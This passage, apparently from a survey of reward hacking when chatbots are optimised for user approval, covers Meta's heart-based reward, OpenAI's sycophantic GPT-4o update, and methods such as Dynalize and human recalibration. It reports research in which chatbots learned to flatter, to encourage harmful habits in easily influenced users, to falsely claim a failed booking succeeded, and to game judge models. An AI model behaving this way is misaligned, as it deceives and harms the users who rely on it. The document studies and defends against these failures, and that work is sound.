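They tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model, OASST as the reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, then also used it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N, then at N = 512:

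| Test | Reward model only | Familiarity only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 / 71.5 | 81.3 / 80.3 | 82.6 / 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 12.3 / 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 / 1.7 | 22.9 / 22.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

On GSM8K the combination did best and lost little accuracy as the number of candidates grew. On the other two tests the selector did better when it ignored the reward model and sent the most familiar reply. That result reflects this reward model's weakness on unfamiliar tasks more than the strength of the penalty. An operator would not know in advance which method would work better.

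Part of the benefit may come from formatting. The instructions required the final answer to follow a particular marker. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reply the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was a long explanation that reached the wrong answer and left out the marker. The adjusted score favoured a short, correct reply in the right format. Formatting is a useful clue in tests like these but has no obvious counterpart in conversation.

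The predictor also must not be too accurate. A full-sized network reproduced the reward model's representations about twice as accurately as a small one, but it led to fewer correct answers because it also reproduced the representations of strange replies. Replacing the reward model's representations with those of an untrained network lowered accuracy at 512 candidates from 81 percent to 75 percent, even with the best λ.

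Yu and colleagues expect their results to carry over to other kinds of task, but familiarity is a riskier guide in conversation than in mathematics. A penalty on unfamiliar replies could filter out gibberish, but it would also penalize an original joke and leave bland replies such as "I don't know" untouched. A predictor trained on a companion chatbot's usual replies would also rate flattery and pleas not to leave as familiar, so the penalty would miss them.

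## Heart reactions and thumbs-up as rewards at Meta and OpenAI

Chai trained its selector mainly on whether people kept chatting. Meta and OpenAI used a more direct sign of users' opinions, the heart or thumbs-up they can leave on a reply. Both companies used these reactions to retrain the chatbot itself, whereas Chai left its generator unchanged. Training on hearts made Meta's chatbot say goodbye too often. OpenAI trained a ChatGPT update with a reward based partly on thumbs ratings, and withdrew the update within days because it made the chatbot too flattering.

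### Predicting which replies get hearts

Users of Meta AI, Meta's chatbot, can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. They do so for about 0.1 percent of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward.

Meta chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention, defined as a new user still being active 8 to 14 days after the first day. After controlling for first-day usage, a heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8 percent higher odds of retention. The same increase was associated with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. But people who like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so earning more hearts would not necessarily make anyone return. The association is also tiny at realistic rates. If the heart rate means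 hearts per message, ten points is a hundred times the usual rate. The largest gain Meta later achieved, 0.028 points, would correspond to only about 0.02 percent higher odds of retention.

The reward model is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It reads up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, and estimates the probability that the reply will get a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of ordinary replies get one, so the team raised the share to 10 percent in its million training examples. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the trained model scored the reply with the heart higher 85 percent of the time.

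Those two replies usually come from different conversations, while selection requires comparing replies to the same message. Han and colleagues tested whether this matters on a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between two replies. They kept one reply from each pair at random, labelled it as chosen or rejected, and trained a reward model on these single replies. It was only 3 percent less accurate at picking the preferred reply than a model trained on full pairs. This test is easier than the real task because every prompt had one chosen and one rejected reply, so the prompt gave no clue to the label. Whether a reply gets a heart depends heavily on the user and the topic, so some of the heart model's accuracy, like that of MILABOT's reward model, may come from clues that don't help it choose a reply.

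The heart model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, since users rarely leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct this.

### From selected replies to a new chatbot

The chatbot that Meta trained was a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Besides the heart model, the team used a helpfulness model trained on annotators' comparisons and a safety model trained to penalise harmful replies. Training repeats a short cycle:

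1. The current chatbot writes four replies to a prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring reply becomes a training example, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make that reply more probable. A KL penalty discourages the chatbot from moving far from its starting point.
4. The updated chatbot writes the next four replies.

Each of about 10,000 steps used 128 examples, and a full run took one to two days on 256 processors.

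The effects of selection can accumulate because the chatbot generating the candidates changes each round. If it learned to imitate the selected replies perfectly, the second round would choose the best of four replies that were each already the best of four, which amounts to best-of-16. A third round would amount to best-of-64. Before training on hearts, 0.72 percent of the chatbot's replies contained "bye". If such replies always won, their share would rise to about 3 percent after one round, 11 percent after two and 37 percent after three. Growth is slower in practice because these replies don't always win, the chatbot imitates imperfectly, and the KL penalty limits how much it changes, but repeated rounds can still make a behavior common when the reward model only slightly favors it.

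The helpfulness and safety rewards had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the team tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for the heart reward. Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts, so the heart model alone seems to have scored replies to its prompts, which came from real chats. If so, the training discouraged cheerful but premature goodbyes only indirectly, through the KL penalty and what the chatbot learned from the other prompts.

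### More hearts and more goodbyes

Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions and recorded at least a million prompts for each. The versions differed only in the weight on hearts, so the test shows the effect of rewarding hearts.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that received a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
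| Average score from the helpfulness model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7 percent at the lower weight and 28 percent at the higher one, or by about 97 and 280 hearts per million messages. Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent when calculating significance, but some users send many prompts and leave hearts more readily than others. The smaller gain has a p-value of 0.034, so even modest clustering by user could make it non-significant, while the larger gain is much less vulnerable.

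The helpfulness score fell by about 4 percent and 16 percent. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero. If score differences translate into preferences as the model's training assumes, annotators would prefer the original chatbot's reply to the weight-0.3 version's about 56 percent of the time.

The new versions wrote more cheerfully and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed about the same length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as before. In one example, the trained chatbot answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish several times, the weight-0.3 version said goodbye each time.

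The habit comes from the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one as the average message. Satisfied users press the button around the time of the farewell, but an earlier farewell doesn't satisfy them sooner. This is the causal form of Goodhart's law. Chai's continuation label would have had the opposite bias, since it counts a reply that ends the conversation as a failure.

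Goodbyes probably account for little of the gain in hearts. The share of replies containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points at the higher weight. If these extra replies were still twice as likely to receive a heart, they would raise the total number of hearts by about 2 percent, but the total rose by 28 percent. Other closing phrases may have contributed, but the warmer tone probably mattered more. It is harder to tell whether that tone was an improvement, because Han and colleagues do not report retention for the three versions, although they used retention to justify using hearts.

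They describe the weight-0.1 version as free of visible reward hacking because it did not repeat its goodbyes, but its use of "bye" had nearly tripled. Its increase in goodbyes was about 60 percent as large as the stronger version's, while its gain in hearts was only about 35 percent as large. Reading conversations for obvious repetition can therefore miss a change that shows up in simple word counts.

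### What a correlation of 0.95 can show

The team had tested the heart model on ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot. They compared the average score it gave each version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in hearts that version produced in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which is still a strong relationship. Han and colleagues conclude that they can predict whether any new model will earn more hearts.

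That conclusion goes too far, because nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the heart model's score. The heart model predicted the effects of differences that arose for other reasons. Suppose it overrated goodbyes, but all ten versions said "bye" equally often. The error would add the same amount to every version's score and would not change the correlation. A chatbot trained on the score can say "bye" far more often than any of the ten, so the error would raise its score more than theirs. The MIT team's cheerful bot failed for the same reason.

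The two versions trained on hearts provide a small test of whether the heart model still predicts hearts after a chatbot is trained to score well on it. The model's average score rose by 18 percent for one version and 33 percent for the other, while actual hearts rose by 9.7 percent and 28 percent. The score rose more than hearts did in both cases, but the differences are within the margins of error, so the heart model still seems to have been a fair guide to hearts after this much training.

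The main failure was that hearts did not reliably indicate a good conversation, and the correlation of 0.95 did not measure whether they did. Even a perfect predictor of hearts would have favoured farewells in the recorded chats. Han and colleagues advise developers to combine the heart score with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone.

### Learning which users to mislead

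A chatbot that says goodbye too early does little harm, but training on approval might also teach it to give dangerous advice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They used simulated users because an experiment with real people would have been costly and ethically difficult.

In their main setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a problem such as gambling, smoking or violence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote thousands of these opening messages, each with a short profile of the user. Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the therapist and, with different instructions, also rated each reply from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to make the thumbs-up replies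 more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely, then repeated the process with new conversations.

When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, harmful replies appeared within a few rounds, even though the chatbot had started with safety training. In one case, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that her plan to take medication from work and sell it was clever. In another setting, a booking tool always failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

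The researchers then made only some of the users easily influenced, with profiles describing them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. It gave opposite advice to two users whose messages and profiles were almost identical apart from their character traits.

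A hypothetical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose easily influenced users rate encouragement 9 and caution 4, while other users rate encouragement 2 and caution 8. If the chatbot can't tell the two groups apart, encouragement earns the higher average rating only when more than about 55 percent of users are easily influenced. If it can tell them apart, encouraging only the easily influenced users raises the average rating, however few of them there are. When they make up 2 percent of users, the average rises only from 7.92 to 8.02, so a company that looked at averages would barely notice.

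In follow-up tests where half the users were easily influenced, the chatbot learned to target them even without a profile that called them gullible. When the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue, it learned to exploit the difference faster than before. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made it more careful. When both groups opened with the same messages, the chatbot had to infer a user's type from the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with easily influenced users and 20 percent of those with others.

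Adding safety examples did little to stop this, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of them, but the chatbot still became harmful. Among the replies that passed, slightly more permissive ones earned higher ratings, and training pushed the chatbot further in that direction, to extremes the filter would have removed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot began to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the new behaviour. When 2 percent of users were easily influenced, the chatbot scored the same on these tests as it had before training.

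### How realistic the simulated users are

The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. Parts of the setup are also artificial. The booking tool never worked, and in the setting where users considered trying something risky, doing it reliably turned out well. The training data were also unusually informative, because the simulation rated every conversation and real users rarely leave ratings.

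Simulated users can also differ from real ones in ways that nobody intended. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. In chats with humans, sycophancy on one side encouraged it on the other, but when a simulated user became more sycophantic, the chatbot became less so on its next turn. Williams and colleagues used conversations of one or two turns, so differences that build up over a long chat matter less for their work. A simulated user who is too easy to please from the start could still distort their results.

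They reply that their argument needs only a small minority of users to behave this way. In a post also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they add that the number of such users probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even though Paris makes up a small part of its training data. Their point is plausible for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, although rare examples also compete with everything else the chatbot learns.

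In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own moral judgment or take over personal decisions. For example, Claude sometimes confirmed a user's belief in an elaborate plot against them. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. It was well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice in ways that did not reflect their values, which they often regretted. Users may therefore approve of a harmful reply because they haven't recognised the harm.

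The comparison doesn't show how the same users would have rated better replies, or that every reward model learns to prefer harmful ones. Sharma and colleagues also sampled up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful replies, and selected among them with a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of harmful ones much. The preference model was less of a risk than using users' thumbs ratings directly might have been, but it gave little protection.

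Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later studied what happens when the chatbot can't see what each user wants. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained a small language model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, varying the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

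Before training, the model told 34 percent of the posters at fault that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this rate about the same, but it rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10 points added to their share. The model still distinguished posters at fault from the rest as well as before, but it approved of both groups more often. Asking for honesty barely helped, as approval rose by 11 points among posters who asked the model to say if they were wrong and by 13 points among those who didn't.

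When the users stated their goals during training, the model behaved more like the one in the earlier simulation. It approved of nearly everyone who wanted validation and became stricter with most others. Zhang and colleagues used one family of simulated users, and the size of the effect varied between training runs. Still, the results of the two experiments are compatible. Training on the reactions of a mixed population can make a chatbot exploit particular users when it can identify them and become more lenient with everyone when it can't. A real chatbot may do both, because conversations and stored memories reveal some users' wishes but not others'.

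### How selection increases agreement

Undeserved approval of this kind is a form of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as affirming a user's stated or implied view even when that view conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. Some researchers also include excessive praise and other attempts to win approval. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic, so sycophancy is hard to detect by counting agreeable replies.

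The origin of sycophancy is partly unsettled. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's preference data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. But some researchers have found sycophancy in models before any training on human feedback, while others did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Feedback may therefore strengthen a tendency that already exists.

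Shapira and colleagues prove when best-of-N does this. Let g be 1 for a sycophantic reply and 0 for any other, and let U be the share of the chatbot's ordinary replies that score no higher than this one. Selecting the best of N replies changes the rate of sycophancy by

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Since best-of-N favours replies near the top of the ranking, it increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are over-represented there, even if their average score is ordinary.

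Suppose 10 percent of replies are sycophantic, and half of these fill the top 5 percent of scores while the other half fill the bottom 5 percent. Their average rank is the same as that of the other replies, so comparing averages shows no bias. Picking the higher-scoring of two replies leaves the sycophancy rate at 10 percent, but picking the highest-scoring of four raises it to 18.5 percent, and picking the highest-scoring of 16 raises it to 56 percent. A chatbot trained repeatedly on its best replies, as at Meta, can also become more sycophantic without ever drawing more than four replies at a time.

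The formula describes how selection uses a given reward, so a reward that favours honest corrections strongly enough can also make sycophancy rarer. Adding a second reward can upset that balance, which OpenAI believes happened in one of its updates.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours.

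The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. ChatGPT's training already used reward signals for correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies, among others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable replies, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

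An example with invented scores shows how that could happen. Suppose a reply that corrects the user scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.3 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs score has 20 percent of the total weight, the correction wins by 0.70 to 0.58. At 40 percent, the flattering reply wins by 0.66 to 0.60, even though the correction still scores higher on the primary reward. OpenAI has not published the actual weights or how it converted thumbs into a reward.

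This explanation is OpenAI's own, and the company calls it an early assessment. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial separately but may have contributed to the flattery once they were combined. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days earlier, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account includes a comparison with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery it caused. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Meta's experiment supports a stronger causal claim about its heart reward, because Meta changed only the weight on that reward.

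Several checks before release missed the problem. Offline tests of subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat mostly looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users in it seemed to like the new model. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices between replies, and patterns of use, but the thumbs ratings aren't an independent check on a model trained to earn them.

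Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against favourable measurements and released the update because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call" and said the testers had noticed something its measurements had missed.

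In response, the company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour or personality block a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models before release. Volunteer testing could repeat the original mistake if the company mainly asked whether people liked the model. Sycophancy tests measure the problem more directly, though those in the two simulation studies missed much of the change. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed even as their model approved of many more people who were at fault. The change was clear in a test that separated those people from the rest and included requests for honesty.

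OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting and using feedback, but it did not explain how it would measure this. One way would be to ask people about earlier advice after they had seen its results. This might reveal some of the regret that an immediate thumbs-up misses, but people who still believed a false claim would probably still approve of the reply that had confirmed it.

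## Keeping a dialogue reward from being gamed during training

OpenAI recognised the flattery in its GPT-4o update only after release. Developers can look for such faults while a model is training and correct the reward before the faults spread. Four teams tried this with extra rules, reference answers, penalties written during training, and regular human ratings. All four relied on a reward model or a judge, which is a language model that grades replies, because no program can check whether a conversational reply is good.

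### Blocking exploits one at a time

Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to predict what a person would say next in everyday conversations. The model wrote 16 replies at a time, and another copy of Qwen2.5-3B scored them against the person's actual reply. Each reply earned up to one point for having the same meaning as the actual reply and up to one for including the same information.

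The model learned to write very long replies, reaffirm earlier statements, ask unnecessary questions and repeat recent turns word for word. It also put several alternative replies in parentheses. The second half of the reward probably encouraged this, since a longer reply is more likely to contain the right information. The researchers filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the model learned new ones.

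They measured quality in two other ways. The first was the log-probability the model gave to the person's real reply, where values closer to zero are better. In the second, two people compared 100 of each model's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which.

| Training | Judge's score, out of 2 | Log-probability of real reply | Preferred to real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
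| Judge's reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, reasoning before replying | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Imitating real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Reasoning rewarded for predicting real replies | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The last method worked best and needs no judge. The model writes its reasoning, and its reward is the log-probability it then gives to the real reply. If it gives that reply a probability of 0.2 after one line of reasoning and 0.05 after another, the rewards are −1.6 and −3.0, so training favours the first. Padding can't raise the reward, because the real reply is fixed. The 2.5-point lead over plain imitation is only five of 200 judgements and could be chance. The method also teaches a model to talk like the people in its data, which may not be what users want from a chatbot.

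The evidence for using Qwen as the judge was weak. On 50 examples, scores from the much larger Claude Opus 4.5 correlated above 0.5 with human ratings for both qualities in the reward. The team used Qwen because it was cheaper and its scores correlated above 0.5 with Claude's. But if both correlations were 0.5, the correlation between Qwen's scores and human ratings could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Two equal correlations would have to exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that it was positive. The exploits were less effective against Claude, so a stronger judge might at least have delayed them.

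### Reference answers and binary rewards

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot using two binary rewards. The first is 1 if a judge rates the reply as more empathetic than a reference answer, and the second is 1 if a judge classifies the reply as written by a human. Both judges are generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

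For comparison, the team trained the chatbot with WorldPM, a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. The chatbot's replies soon grew to the maximum length, because WorldPM had learned to overvalue length from preference data in which the better answer was usually the longer one. WorldPM had been more accurate on test data, at 98 percent against the generative model's 93, though the generative model faced a stricter test in which it had to choose correctly with the two answers in both orders. Accuracy on a fixed test did not show how easily a chatbot could exploit the reward.

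Two changes to the reward delayed the exploit. The first was to use WorldPM's estimate of the probability that a reply would beat a reference answer, and the exploit then appeared after about 4,000 training samples instead of 3,000. The second was to make the reward binary. Suppose three replies of increasing length have estimated probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. A continuous reward favours the longest, but a binary reward gives all three a 1, so extra words don't increase it. However, if only the long replies beat the reference, a binary reward also favours length.

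With the generative model, the reward rose steadily and the replies did not grow excessively long. That model also differed from WorldPM in size and training, and the team paired it with the human-likeness reward, so it's unclear from the experiment which difference mattered most.

The team first used general-purpose language models as judges for the human-likeness reward, and the chatbot learned to produce strange text that they accepted as human. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated one rambling declaration that ended "you, you, you" as human-written with 95 percent confidence. On a collection of such exploits, three leading models correctly classified only 12.5 to 32.3 percent. A judge trained for the task, which saw only the reply, correctly classified 90.6 percent, but the chatbot exploited it too, with replies that sounded natural but made little sense in context. A judge that also read the conversation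 worked better in training, even though it correctly classified only 31.3 percent of the old exploits, so accuracy on known exploits is a poor test of whether a judge will resist new ones.

The finished chatbot succeeded in 14 of 30 conversations with simulated users in distress, while the model it started from succeeded in none. On a private test of memory, consistency and common sense, it scored 35 percent, down from 45. Neither comparison includes a chatbot trained on WorldPM, so the results reflect the whole training process and don't isolate the effect of the repairs.

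### Writing penalties as exploits appear

The Dynalize method looks for exploits throughout training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested it on counselling replies and short stories. The reward for a reply is

reward-model score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered.

Penalties enter and leave the list as follows:

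1. Every five training steps, the system samples 32 recent replies, two for each of 16 prompts. It marks which ones scored above the average for their prompt, since training will make those more common.
2. A large language model, GLM 5.2, looks for faults that the high-scoring replies share. It describes each fault precisely enough for a judge to recognise it in a single reply. It must find examples under at least two prompts.
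3. A second check discards any proposal that an existing penalty already covers. At most one new penalty enters the list at a time.
4. A smaller and faster judge checks every new reply against the whole list.
5. The system removes a penalty once none of the replies in a training step trigger it.

Suppose a reply that opens with "Okay" and asks two questions scores 1.6 on the reward model, and a more direct reply scores 1.2. Without penalties, training favours the first reply. If the first reply triggers two penalties, its reward falls to 0.6 and training favours the second. The search runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

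When the team trained on the reward model alone, the share of counselling replies opening with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 percent, and almost all the stories came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Dynalize found 20 faults in counselling and 15 in story writing, including stacked questions, unrequested explanations and needless epilogues.

The team used two outside tests. In the counselling test, *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays a patient and another grades the conversation from 1 to 6. In the story test, EQ-Bench, a model grades the writing from 0 to 100.

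| | Reward model only | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: reward-model score at end | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Counselling: MindEval, best and end | 3.69, 3.39 | 3.92, 3.84 |
| Stories: reward-model score at end | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| Stories: EQ-Bench, best and end | 58.9, 56.0 | 62.1, 60.8 |

Stopping training at the best point would have avoided most of the damage, but Dynalize did better still. About half of its final lead on MindEval came from one of the five graded qualities, which covers whether replies are worded naturally and avoid formulas. The penalties target much the same thing, so the lead is weaker evidence of better counselling.

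Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs in which the better reply triggered no penalties and the worse one triggered at least one. The chatbot exploited the new reward model too, and MindEval scores again rose and then fell. Most of the faults were new, though stacked questions and needless restatement came back. No people rated the added pairs, and the old reward model helped choose the better replies, so any bias the penalties missed could carry over to the new model.

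### Recalibrating with fresh human ratings

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used human ratings to recalibrate both the generative reward model used in training and a separate judge used for testing. Every two weeks, annotators rated replies from the latest versions of Beam, a large open-weight model, and from rival models on 200 to 300 prompts. They gave an overall preference and rated nine attributes: safety, correctness, following constraints, understanding intent, coverage, proactivity, focus, clarity and tone.

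In the ratings, coverage influenced people's preferences most when early versions of Beam left things out, but focus became more important for later versions. A reward model calibrated only once would have kept rewarding extra material after people had started to find it distracting.

During training, the reward model compared Beam's reply with a fixed answer from another model and rated it on a five-level scale from strongly worse to strongly better. Finer scores worked less well because they gave trivial improvements nearly the maximum reward. With the first version of this recipe, quality on the company's test peaked early and then collapsed as Beam exploited the reward. Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and to comparison answers that were harder to beat, and added a length penalty. Beam had also begun asking needless questions, which it learned from tasks that required asking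 for missing information. Two more graders lowered the reward for replies that included unnecessary content or withheld an answer. The company set the weight of each penalty by how often the grader's verdicts matched human labels.

Reflection AI could also predict some bad habits before training. It estimated that a behaviour spreads at a rate proportional to

g × p × (1 − p),

where p is the share of replies that show it and g is how far its reward lies above the alternatives, in standard deviations. The rate describes the growth of the behaviour's log-odds. For the same g, a habit found in half of all replies spreads about 25 times as fast as one found in 1 percent. The company measured both quantities in a few dozen groups of replies and changed the reward where a bad habit was likely to spread. Dynalize can only react to faults that have already appeared in several replies, but this method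 needs someone to think of the fault first.

The testing judge predicted that people would prefer Beam to a rival, GLM-5.2, 56.5 percent of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3 percent of the time. With 300 prompts, the human figure would have a margin of error of nearly six points, so the match is this close partly by luck. The company took five ratings of each pair and averaged the three that agreed most, which hides real differences in taste. Training used only the first message of each conversation, so it could not correct faults that become tiresome over many turns.

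Other evidence supports repeated recalibration. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found in a controlled benchmark that overoptimisation tended to decrease over successive rounds of retraining the reward model. However, some ways of starting each new round often failed to undo early damage to the chatbot.

### When the outside measure is another model

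Each team needed a measure of quality that the training had not compromised. Reflection AI and Gandhi and colleagues used human raters for at least part of their evaluations, but the main results for Echo-N1 and Dynalize relied on language models as judges.

Echo-N1's measure is the least independent. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Echo-N1's reference answers, helped to create its preference data and then judged the 30 test conversations. A chatbot that had only learned what Gemini rates highly would score well. A panel of four models also gave Echo-N1 a higher score than its starting model, 75 points to 52, but Gemini was one of the four.

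Dynalize has a similar problem, since GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients and graded the conversations. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models grade the same conversations, and Dynalize's final lead was at least as large with both. This makes it less likely that the lead came from a bias specific to GLM's grading, though GLM still played every patient.

MindEval's scores also match expert opinion only loosely. In Pombal and colleagues' validation, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.38 with the average of four psychologists. Ignoring ties, the judge and the psychologists' average put about 69 percent of pairs of conversations in the same order. The psychologists agreed with one another no better, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.39. The psychologists also found the simulated patients too open and too ready to accept suggestions. The validation used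 Claude as the judge, while the Dynalize experiments used GLM. Three people worked on both MindEval and Dynalize, at the same company, Sword Health. The measured decline is still real, because anyone can count the replies that open with "Okay", but it is unclear whether Dynalize made the counselling better for patients.

Agreement between several judges can also mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a stronger one, then trained chatbots on the small judges' scores. When the small judges gave only a score, the stronger judge's ratings of the chatbots eventually fell, which exposed the hacking. When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the stronger judge's ratings rose, but the chatbots had learned to write replies that it overrated too. GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training,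 also overrated those replies. On a public test that GPT-4.1 judges, a chatbot with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90 percent of creative-writing comparisons. A steadily rising reward from a reasoning judge, as in Echo-N1, is therefore weak evidence of quality unless people also read the replies.

### Repairs for a selector

Most of these fixes also work for a selector that leaves the generator unchanged. The problem is milder in that case, because the selector's choices don't build up over rounds of training the way the goodbyes from Meta's chatbot did.

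Penalties are the easiest to transfer. Developers can compare the replies the selector sends with those it rejects, describe the faults that are more common in the sent replies, and subtract points for them. A new penalty takes effect immediately. Alana's handwritten deduction for dull replies worked this way in 2017. But a judge would have to check every candidate while the user waits, and a penalty can't help if all the candidates share the fault.

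Reference answers don't help a selector that uses a scalar reward model. Comparing every candidate with the same reference subtracts the same number from each score, so the ranking stays the same. A generative judge that reads each candidate together with the reference could rank the candidates differently.

Binary rewards can help if the selector picks at random among the candidates that pass. If a quarter of ordinary replies pass, no reply can become more than four times as likely, however many candidates there are. In the earlier example, 2 percent of candidates were worthless replies with the highest scores. Always choosing the top score from 64 candidates sent a worthless reply 73 percent of the time, while choosing at random from the top quarter would send one 8 percent of the time. Average true quality would be about 0.32 standard deviations above that of an ordinary good-faith reply,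 compared with at most 0.23 for always choosing the top score. Developers would have to test where to set the pass mark, because the result depends on it.

Fresh human ratings suit a selector well because its generator doesn't change between rounds. Raters should mostly see replies that the current selector chooses. Each recalibration changes those choices, so developers would still need new ratings afterwards.
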